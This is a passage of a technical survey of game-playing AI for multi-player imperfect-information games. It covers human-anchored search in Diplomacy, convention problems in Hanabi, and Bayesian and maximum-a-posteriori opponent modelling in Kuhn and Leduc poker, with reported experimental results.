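A difference in skill cannot explain these results. If either agent were simply the better player, a lone copy of it should have done well among six copies of the other, but SearchBot and DORA both scored below 14.3% in that position. The clearest evidence comes from a second DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained in the same way from a different random seed. The original scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the original. Each agent had evidently learned its own habits of attack and support, much as players of the majority game may settle on 0 or on 1.

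Bakhtin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play can find one that does not fit human play. The matches show only that the players' habits are incompatible, since nobody measured how much one player could gain by changing strategy at a table of seven DORAs. Even in the two-player version, where DORA beat the best humans, a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. But incompatible habits are a problem for a player at a table of strangers whether or not those habits form an exact equilibrium.

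Starting from human games helped, but the advantage shrank with further self-play. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. Bakhtin and colleagues had tried to slow the drift away from human play by keeping the network that proposes moves during training fixed at its human-trained starting point. When they let this network learn too, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

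### Anchoring the search to human play

The obvious remedy is to keep pulling the program back towards human play throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this in a successor called Diplodocus. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Its strategy for player $i$, written $\tau_i$, is the anchor. During the search each player maximises

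$$\tilde u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})=u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})-\lambda_i\sum_a\sigma_i(a)\log\frac{\sigma_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\sigma_i$ is from the anchor. It is zero when they are identical and becomes large if the player often chooses actions that humans almost never choose. A larger weight $\lambda_i$ penalizes departures from human play more heavily.

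After many iterations, the search gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda_i},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the action's average payoff against the other players' strategies in the search. Suppose humans choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer action scores 0.05 more. With $\lambda_i=0.1$ the player chooses the better action 15% of the time, and with $\lambda_i=0.01$ it does so 94% of the time.

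On each iteration of its search, Diplodocus draws a separate $\lambda$ for each player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the simulated players range from nearly human to nearly free of the anchor. It chooses its own move with $\lambda=0.0001$, except on the first turn. The effect resembles a restricted Nash response, which also lies between an equilibrium and a best response to a model. Here, however, the model covers a whole population of players, and the simulated players depart from it only where they gain enough by doing so.

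Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the method has low regret under the penalised payoff and, in two-player zero-sum games, converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game. With seven players, the theoretical guarantees are as limited as they were for CFR.

### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program, and all players were anonymous. The humans knew that a program was playing but not which player it was, and they received hourly pay, which reduced the incentive to collude. Four programs played 50 games each: Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA. The two Diplodocus programs used different values of $\lambda$ in training, and BRBot trained as an approximate best response to six pure imitators.

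In a separate test, all seven players were drawn at random from a pool containing the agent under test and eight other programs, which produced games with mixed opponents. Scores are percentages, given with one standard error. The Elo ranking includes the 43 participants, human or program, with at least five games.

| Agent | Score against people | Rank in the tournament | Score in the mixed pool |
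|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27 ± 4 | 1 | 28 ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26 ± 4 | 3 | 29 ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23 ± 4 | 6 | 18 ± 1 |
| DORA | 13 ± 3 | 32 | 13 ± 1 |

DORA scored close to an equal share against people, but Diplodocus-High scored about twice as much in the same setting, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The Pluribus experiment did not include such a comparison.

The evidence that Diplodocus outperforms BRBot is weaker. Their scores against people differ by less than one standard error. Diplodocus scored clearly higher in the mixed pool, but five of the pool's eight programs used its own search method, which probably favoured it. Bakhtin and colleagues plausibly suggest that BRBot, the best response, does worse because the imitation network blunders more often than real people do, and BRBot learned to exploit those blunders.

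Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three thought DORA was weak and criticised how it dealt with other players. In one game it repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack, and it often fought too many opponents at once. Two of the experts thought Diplodocus-Low was very strong, while the third thought it was very weak.

Diplodocus's advantage comes from having a rough model of how people play before the game starts. It does not learn the habits of the six individuals at the table, and one expert's main criticism of Diplodocus-High was that it kept proposing the same alliance after a player had declined it. The anchor also has to indicate which convention the others follow. A similar penalty helped little in Ge and colleagues' majority game, where the opponents barely favoured one number over the other.

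### Hanabi, where everyone shares one score

Players depend on one another even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people, who see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of hints and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum team score of 25. A hint can convey far more than its literal content if both players know the convention behind it. Separate training runs can arrive at different conventions, as in MacQueen and Wright's toy version.

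In the latest figures for two-player Hanabi, independent PPO, a standard self-play method, scored 24.5 with itself but 15.6 with partners from other training runs (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026). *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found that two established methods also scored well in self-play and poorly with partners from other runs in games with three, four and five players.

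Partners from other runs share the same program code, so this test might understate the difficulty of playing with another team's agent. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Yokai, another cooperative card game. They trained 11 competent versions of one method, Other-Play, that differed in network design and training settings. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions 4.85, so those details made no measurable difference. But all the agents had learned by the same method.

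Partners with other origins are a harder test. Chirra and colleagues used bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on a large collection of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players have written down. Scores are averages out of 25, and a team that makes too many mistakes gets zero.

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
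|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Independent PPO, more random training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Training with more randomness, which discourages arbitrary conventions, almost completely closed the gap between runs but did not improve play with the human-trained bots. An agent's good results with others trained by the same method are therefore poor evidence of how it will do with unfamiliar players. Likewise, the low vulnerability between CFR+ runs in Leduc poker is poor evidence of how CFR+ will do against other opponents.

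Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret a partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference strategy, which prevents the players from developing a private code. The method worked much better with the human-trained bots but hardly at all with the Will-Hanabi bot.

In the last three rows, a language model wrote a Hanabi-playing program, tested it in self-play and revised it for up to two hours. Given a description of the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote programs that scored almost as well with the Will-Hanabi bot as that bot does with itself (21.1). Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network by self-play, penalizing it for departing from the actions of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the same description. The network scored best with both kinds of unfamiliar partner and lost almost nothing in self-play. Like Diplodocus, it was trained to stay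 close to an anchor, but its anchor comes from a written description instead of records of human play.

Using records of human play has also worked in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents and a group of human experts each played with human strangers. One agent used search with a penalty for departing from human play, and the other was a best response to imitated human play. Both agents did better overall than the experts, although the experts did clearly better when their partners were also experts. The samples were too small to establish much about individual groups.

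### Liar's Poker and mahjong

Liar's Poker is competitive like hold'em, but all players stay in until the end of each round. In the small version that Dewey and colleagues studied, each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either bidding on how often a digit occurs across all hands or challenging the last bid. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder may raise the bid once. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each opponent one unit if it was not.

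The program Solly learned by self-play with a neural network rather than CFR, which its developers judged too slow for this game. Against two elite human players it won 17 units per 100 hands, but the standard error after 100 hands was 15, so it may only have broken even. A program trained to exploit two fixed copies of Solly won about 25 units per 100 hands.

Dewey and colleagues also tested Solly against OpenAI's 2025 language model o3. In the two-player game, Solly won 9 units per 100 hands. Against two copies of o3, it lost 3, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Both copies bid according to their cards and took other players' bids at face value, so each copy's bids gave the other useful information. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion, though nobody had arranged it. They expect that a person who noticed the pattern would easily beat both copies, whereas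 Solly cannot adjust. The test was preliminary. If results varied as much as in the human match, it would take roughly 10,000 rounds to distinguish a loss of 3 units per 100 from zero.

Solly's matches do not include an adaptive program. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in mahjong or liar's dice that compares an equilibrium-style program with an adaptive one at the same table. In mahjong, *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) measured its agents' win rates against a single top-ranked bot. Dewey and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Gendre and Kaneko that applied CFR to multi-player Dudo, a form of liar's dice, but that study covered only single rounds against a generic baseline.

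### Missed profit in Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess has only two players, so an equilibrium strategy is safe there, though it may win less than it could against weak opponents. Each player sees only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that uses a variant of CFR to search for a near-equilibrium strategy before every move. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

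Zhang and Sandholm describe an endgame in which White is slightly behind. White can sacrifice a rook to draw out the black king, then choose at random between two bishop moves that attack the king from different directions. Black cannot see where the attack comes from, so the gamble wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. If it fails, White is down three points of material, roughly a bishop. The gamble is probably White's best move against a perfect opponent. But a weak opponent would probably lose the endgame anyway, so White should play on quietly against one. Obscuro does not model its opponent and takes the gamble regardless.

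Such choices had little effect on Obscuro's results. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and all 1,000 against an opponent that moved at random, so a program built to exploit those players could have won at most three more games. Poker leaves much more room for missed profit because the size of a win matters as well as its frequency.

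## Adapting to several opponents at once

To earn more than an equilibrium strategy at a mixed table, a player has to estimate how each opponent plays and then find a single strategy that does well against all of them together, because a play that profits against one opponent can lose money when another is also in the hand. Suppose Alice reaches the last betting round with a hopeless hand and considers a bluff the size of the pot. Bob folds to such a bet 80% of the time, so against Bob alone the bluff earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 pots. If Carol is also in the hand and folds only 10% of the time, both opponents fold 8% of the time, and the same bluff loses an average of 0.84 pots.

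Poki, which modelled its opponents, had uneven results at mixed tables. It won far more than the CFR program IR16L did at a table with Always-Call and Always-Raise, but it lost money at a table with Always-Raise and Probe.

### A Bayesian agent for three-player poker

Ganzfried and colleagues designed their Bayesian program for a player who has no records of the opponents' earlier play and sees their cards only at a showdown. They tested it in three-player Kuhn poker. Before the match, the program prepares ten candidate strategies for each of the two opponents in each of the three seats, making six sets in all.

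It generates the candidates at random around an exact equilibrium. It first raises every action's equilibrium probability to at least 0.05, since otherwise a single unexpected action could permanently eliminate a candidate. At each information set, it then draws the candidate's action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters $4\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a)$ is the adjusted equilibrium probability of action $a$. The candidates match the adjusted equilibrium on average but vary a good deal. For example, where the equilibrium mixes two actions equally, a candidate's probability for each action has a standard deviation of 0.22.

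For the first 100 hands the program plays an equilibrium strategy and watches. It starts with equal weights on all 100 pairs of candidates, one for each opponent, and updates the weights after every hand by Bayes' rule:

$$w_{\text{new}}(s,s')\;\propto\;w_{\text{old}}(s,s')\,P(o\mid\sigma,\tau_s,\tau'_{s'}).$$

Here $o$ is everything the program observed during the hand, $\sigma$ is its own strategy, and $\tau_s$ and $\tau'_{s'}$ are the two candidates. A pair of candidates gains weight if the observed hand was more likely under that pair than under other pairs.

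Suppose Bob acts last and bets after two checks. One candidate for Bob bets the ten 5% of the time in this situation and another bets it half the time. Both bet the king 95% of the time and the jack 5% of the time. If somebody calls and Bob shows the ten, the second candidate gains a factor of ten on the first. If everybody folds, the program has to average over the cards Bob might have held. When the program itself holds the queen, these are the king, jack and ten, and the candidates would have bet 35% and 50% of the time. The second candidate then gains a factor of only 1.4. (This leaves out what the third player's actions reveal about the missing cards.)

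From the 101st hand on, the program takes a weighted average of each opponent's candidates and plays a best response to the two averages. It keeps updating the weights until the match ends.

### The test against students' programs and exact equilibria

The program played against ten student programs and three exact equilibrium players from the family that Szafron and colleagues derived. The equilibria differ in $\beta$, which controls how often the second player bets weak cards. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each seating order, with duplicated cards. Ganzfried and colleagues then repeated the test with an "uninformed" prior, which centres the candidates on random play. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand. The standard errors in the main test were between 0.4 and 0.6.

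| Player | Candidates around an equilibrium | Candidates around random play |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive program | 48 | −54 |
| Equilibrium with β = 0 | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium with β = 1/8 | 35 | 44 |
| Equilibrium with β = 1/4 | 30 | 40 |
| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | −172 | −175 |

The adaptive program starts with the $\beta=0$ equilibrium strategy, so the fairest comparison is between its profit of 48 and that equilibrium's 37. Adapting raised the profit by about 30%. The published win rates add up to zero, as they should, which removes the main doubt about the earlier test with student programs. The best and worst equilibrium players differ by 7, about ten standard errors, whereas the earlier test found no difference between two equilibria.

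The worst student program accounted for nearly two-thirds of all losses in the main test. Without it, there would have been much less to win, and the advantage from adapting might have been smaller.

The program did about equally well with any opening phase from 0 to 200 hands, so in this game it very quickly learned enough to profit. Longer opening phases reduced its profit because they left fewer hands in which to exploit its opponents. Profit rose with the number of candidates throughout the range tested. Raising the minimum probability too far above 0.05 led to very poor results, probably because it made all the candidates play obvious hands badly.

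### Why equilibrium knowledge made adaptation work

The adaptive program finished second to last when its candidates were centred on random play. For a decision between two actions, the Dirichlet parameters add up to 4 in both versions, so the versions differed only in the strategy at the centre.

Ten random candidates are far too few to include a sensible player. Any competent opponent calls a bet with the king, but a candidate drawn from the uninformed prior has only a 2.8% chance of doing so at least 90% of the time. Three times out of four, none of the ten candidates gets even this one decision right, and each seat has 16 information sets. The program therefore responds to mistakes that its opponents do not make. For example, it may bluff constantly because that is the best response to a player who often folds kings, even though its real opponents call with them.

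Candidates around an equilibrium start with sensible play in every situation, so observations only have to correct them where an opponent plays differently. This matters most in situations that rarely occur or where the cards stay hidden. Diplodocus gained a similar advantage from its model of human play in Diplomacy. Both programs did well because they started with a reasonable idea of how their opponents might play.

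Random play is a good starting point if the opponents do play at random. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, drew 100 opponents for two-player Kuhn poker from the uninformed prior itself. By the end of 3,000 hands, a player with ten random candidates was averaging 0.557 chips per hand. A best response to each opponent's true strategy would have earned 0.576, while the most profitable equilibrium against each opponent earned 0.173.

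### Converging on the true strategy

Ganzfried calls a modelling method *consistent* if its estimate approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows. A method that averages a fixed set of candidate strategies is not consistent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent throws rock 80% of the time and the three candidates throw it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Any weighted average of the candidates throws rock at most 50% of the time, so the estimate cannot reach 80% however many rounds the player observes.

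The method can fail even if the candidates average out to the truth. Suppose the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the candidates' probabilities are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which average to one third for each throw. Three rounds with one throw of each kind have probabilities of 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030 under the three candidates. After 300 rounds in the same proportions, the first candidate has over 600 times the weight of its nearest rival. The player becomes practically certain that the opponent favours paper and scissors, so it always throws scissors in response. This breaks even against the real opponent but would lose every round if the opponent switched to rock.

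Ganzfried's alternative, full maximum a posteriori estimation (FMAP), searches all possible strategies instead of choosing among candidates. Let $y_r$ be the probability that the opponent's own choices produce the sequence of actions $r$. The method maximises

$$\sum_r(\alpha_r-1)\log y_r+\sum_t\log\Big(\sum_{r\in o_t}q_r\,y_r\Big).$$

The first sum expresses the prior. The second adds the log-likelihoods of the hands so far. Here $o_t$ contains every sequence compatible with what the player saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ weights each sequence by the probability of the cards it requires. When all the $\alpha_r$ are at least 1, the function is concave, so a search that keeps moving uphill will reach the best estimate. Against the 100 random Kuhn opponents, FMAP overtook the candidate method within the first hundred hands and was earning 0.573 by the end, almost as much as the true best response.

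FMAP is consistent only if the player keeps gathering the right information. A player who always bets the king learns how the opponent responds to a bet, but never how the opponent responds to a check. A player who keeps playing best responses may never fill such gaps. Even reaching all the opponent's information sets is not enough if the hidden cards leave several explanations for what happened.

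### How many hands learning takes

Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how much data such methods need in two-player Leduc poker, where each player has 468 information sets. Their score is the profit lost through errors in the opponent model, divided by the profit lost by assuming the opponent plays at random. A score of 0 means the responses were perfect, and a score of 1 means the model did no better than assuming random play.

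One method assumes that the opponent mixes strategies from a library of 48 and estimates the proportions. Another, observation-induced strategy reconstruction (OISR), needs no library. It solves much the same problem as FMAP but considers only the information sets that the opponent might have reached in the observed hands, which made it 32 to 269 times faster on average.

| Opponent in Leduc poker | Method | Hands observed | Score |
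|---|---|---|---|
| Uses strategies from the library | Library | 47 | below 0.07 |
| Uses strategies from the library | Library | 468 | below 0.01 |
| Random strategy outside the library | OISR | 46,800 | 0.058 |
| Random strategy outside the library | FMAP | 46,800 | 0.040 |

A good library reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of hundreds. But against opponents outside the library, the method scored about 1 or worse at every sample size. The professionals who faced Pluribus took 12 days to play 10,000 hands, so 46,800 hands would take them about eight weeks. Leduc is also a much smaller game than the no-limit Texas hold'em they played.

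The hands in the table came from a player who chose every action at random, which would lose too much in a real match. In a separate test over 4,680 hands, the program had to learn while playing best responses to its current model. Against opponents outside the library, OISR averaged a score of 0.49, where lower is better. Choosing at random in 10% of its decisions satisfied the conditions for convergence but worsened the average to 1.4, because over this many hands exploration lost far more than it gained.

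### The cost of more opponents

The Kuhn agent needs much more computation as the table grows. With $k$ candidates per opponent and seat, it considers $k^{n-1}$ combinations at an $n$-player table, so ten candidates give 100 combinations with three players and 100,000 with six. It also models each opponent separately in each seat, which takes 6 models with three players and 30 with six. Evidence for each model accumulates more slowly at the six-player table, because an opponent sits in any given seat once every six hands instead of once every three.

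The program cannot simply model the opponents one by one, because some cards stay hidden. Suppose Alice holds the queen and checks, Bob bets, and Carol and Alice fold. Nobody shows a card. Bob may have had the king and Carol a weak card, or Carol may have folded the king to a bluff. If Alice starts to believe that Carol folds kings, she should also suspect Bob of bluffing more often.

This dependence also spoils FMAP's concave function. Let $x$ be the probability that Bob plays soundly and $y$ the probability that Carol does. If an observation fits only two sound players or two unsound ones, its likelihood is

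$$xy+(1-x)(1-y),$$

which is 1 when both probabilities are 0 or both are 1 but only 1/2 when both are 1/2. A search that moves uphill may end at either extreme, and with real data the two will not be equally good. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly restrict their guarantees to one opponent.

Ganzfried points out that a player also has to keep the joint distribution over the opponents' strategies to predict payoffs correctly. The Kuhn agent keeps weights for pairs of candidate strategies, but it averages each opponent's strategies separately before responding, which discards the correlation between them, as in the coin game. The agent still won its tournament, but this approximation could do more harm in a game where more cards stay hidden.

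### Treating strangers as copies of an average player

On a large gaming site, a player could instead use a single model of the whole population. Ge and colleagues showed that opponents drawn at random from a large pool are, on average, nearly equivalent to copies of the pool's average strategy.

The proof compares two ways of drawing the opponents. Real seating never puts the same person in two seats, but playing against independent copies of the average is equivalent to drawing opponents with repeats allowed. The two differ only when someone is drawn twice. With six seats and 10,000 players, the five draws contain a repeat about once in 1,000 times. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so a repeat can change the result by at most 2, and the expected difference is at most about 0.002. Ge and colleagues' simpler bound, $2(n-2)^2/N$ for $n$ seats and a pool of $N$ players, gives 0.0032.

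An error of that size would still be larger than any strong player's advantage in six-player poker. The true difference is probably much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every repeat turns the largest possible win into the largest possible loss.

The population model can use every hand that anyone in the pool plays, and the computation it requires does not grow with the number of opponents. But a player who relies on it cannot take advantage of knowing who is at the table. In the minority game, where the odd one out wins 1, suppose half the players in a large pool always choose 0 and half always choose 1. Against the average strategy, every action has an expected payoff of 0. A player who recognises the two opponents can earn 1 when they choose the same number and loses 1/2 when they choose different ones, for an average of 0.25.

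### Learning an equal share, or copying it

Once the opponents all use the same strategy, a player can learn to secure an equal share of the payoff, which is zero in the games Ge and colleagues study. If that strategy never changes, they prove that the no-regret algorithm Hedge has an average payoff over $T$ rounds of at least

$$u^*-C\sqrt{\frac{\log(A/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is a constant, and $u^*$ is the payoff of the best fixed action against the opponents. Since the player could always copy the opponents and average zero, $u^*$ is never negative. The possible shortfall halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

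For opponents who change gradually, Ge and colleagues add up, from round to round, the largest change in any action's expected payoff and call the total $V_T$. They use an algorithm that runs copies of Hedge over many different stretches of time and gives more weight to those that have been doing well, so that old evidence does not dominate. Apart from constants and logarithms, its average payoff is at least

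$$u^\dagger-(V_T/T)^{1/3},$$

where $u^\dagger$ is the average payoff of a player who best responds in every single round.

A much simpler method is to copy one particular opponent, repeating in each round the action that opponent took in the round before. If the opponents' strategy has not changed, the player is using the same strategy as everyone else and averages zero by symmetry. The player's expected average payoff is at least $-(V_T+1)/T$, because it loses only through changes in the opponents' strategy between rounds.

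Suppose the payoffs shift by 0.001 per round on average over a very long match. Copying then guarantees about −0.001, while the learning algorithm guarantees about $u^\dagger-0.1$, where $u^\dagger$ is what a perfect response in every round would earn. If $u^\dagger$ is only 0.05, the learning algorithm might lose 0.05, so copying has the better guarantee. If $u^\dagger$ is 0.3, learning is clearly better. Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve substantially on either rate in every game.

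These theorems assume that the player sees the opponents' actions after every round. In poker, an "action" in this sense is a complete plan for the hand, but playing a hand reveals only one path through that plan, often without showing the opponent's cards. A poker player therefore can't copy an opponent's last action and would have to learn to imitate the opponent from many hands.

### Switching between human styles

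In *Team of Rivals*, Shapira, Rom and colleagues (2026) built Havoc, a six-player no-limit poker program containing eight neural networks that each imitate one professional from the published Pluribus hands. They trained one network on everybody's decisions and then adjusted a copy of it to each professional. In 80% to 87% of decisions, the copies correctly predicted whether their professional would fold, call or raise. A ninth network, the master, selects which imitator makes each decision. The researchers trained the master on the money won or lost in 9,240 simulated hands.

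In simulations without Havoc, an imitation of Pluribus earned more than any of the human imitations. Shapira and colleagues then had Havoc play 4,000 hands against the Pluribus imitation and four of the human imitations. Havoc averaged 0.013 per hand and the Pluribus imitation −0.007. They also left each of the eight professionals out of Havoc's training in turn, then played Havoc against the one left out. Havoc made a profit in all eight cases and earned more than that opponent in seven. Against a player based on GPT-4, which is far behind current models, Havoc earned 0.012 and the GPT-4 player 0.005.

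These results are weak evidence about the real Pluribus, since an imitation that predicts 84% of its actions and does no search may play much worse. They are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit for the earnings. If the unit is a big blind and the hands varied as much as those in the Pluribus experiment, the standard error over 4,000 hands would be about 0.14 big blinds, seven times the difference between Havoc and the imitation. If the unit is a stack of 100 big blinds, one imitated professional was losing 1.7 big blinds per hand before Havoc joined the table, far more than the 0.25 it would have lost by folding every hand.

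The benefit of switching is uncertain too. Havoc used its imitation of player 7 in 77% of decisions with one opponent left in the hand, and in 99% with five. At the tables with the Pluribus imitation, the imitation of player 7 earned 0.012 by itself, almost as much as Havoc. The test without player 7 is better evidence for the method, since Havoc earned 0.012 and the imitation of player 7 earned 0.005.

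Shapira and colleagues point to Havoc's changes of imitator, which average 0.77 in hands where it makes two decisions. But a master that chose among the eight imitators at random would average 0.88.

Havoc also doesn't learn about individual opponents. The master's inputs are the betting in the current hand, the size of the pot, its position and its chance of winning, but not who the opponents are or how they played earlier hands. It therefore can't distinguish a habitual caller from a cautious professional when both make the same call. Shapira and colleagues call the program "identity-blind" and name opponent models as a main goal for future work.

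### Opponents who change or set traps

The Kuhn agent does track individuals, but it gives earlier hands as much weight as recent ones. Of the two candidate strategies for Bob, the cautious one bets the ten 5% of the time and the loose one bets it 50% of the time. If Bob shows twenty bluffs with the ten, the evidence favours the loose candidate by a factor of $10^{20}$. If he then stops bluffing, each ten that he checks and shows favours the cautious candidate by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The agent would need about 72 of these showdowns to cancel the evidence from the bluffs, and until then it would keep calling Bob's bets too often.

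An opponent could mislead the agent on purpose. Bob might show the twenty bluffs and then bet only with good cards, and the agent would keep calling. The Kuhn agent finished first even though some of the students' programs may have changed strategy during their matches. But this is weak evidence that it could withstand such a trap, since nobody had built a program to deceive it.

If the agent forgot old hands faster, its mistakes would end sooner, but it would have fewer observations for each estimate. Modeling an unfamiliar Leduc player takes thousands of hands, so a program at a larger table needs to remember most of what it has seen.

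### No guaranteed value from which to budget risk

Against one opponent, a player can limit the damage by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes, because equilibrium play always secures the value of the game. Against several opponents, the most a player can guarantee is its maxmin value, and risking only gains above that value offers little protection.

In the majority game, tossing a coin guarantees a player an average of −1/2 per round. If the two opponents choose different numbers, the player is always in the majority and earns 1/2, which is 1 more than the guarantee. With a balance of 1, the player may then use any strategy in the next round, since it can't lose more than 1. This accounting is correct, but it guarantees only an average of at least −1/2 per round, when an equal share would be 0.

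Starting the account at the equilibrium payoff would not work either, because the equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that payoff. An opponent's errors also no longer reliably add to the account. In the hold'em example, Carol's bad call lost money for both her and Alice, and Bob won it.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted Nash responses to games with several opponents. The player assumes that each opponent $i$ follows the player's model of it with probability $\varepsilon_i$ and otherwise plays a best response. The player can set a different $\varepsilon_i$ for each opponent to trust some models more than others. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who best responds minimizes the player's payoff, but with more players that opponent only maximizes its own, so the method doesn't protect against two opponents who hurt the player by accident or by working together.

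A program could also check each change of strategy before using it. When Li and Huang replaced one player's strategy in part of six-player Kuhn poker with a best response to the assumed opponents, the best-response gap rose by more than 0.02 antes every time. Their certificate detected all these updates. However, the gap measures the effect of one player changing strategy at a time, and an adaptive player at a mixed table must also account for several opponents who all differ from its models of them.

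Three-player Kuhn poker is small enough that researchers could measure that risk directly by stopping the adaptive agent after 3,000 hands, fixing its current strategy, and calculating the most that any pair of opponents could win from it. Ganzfried and colleagues report only what the agent won against the opponents it played.
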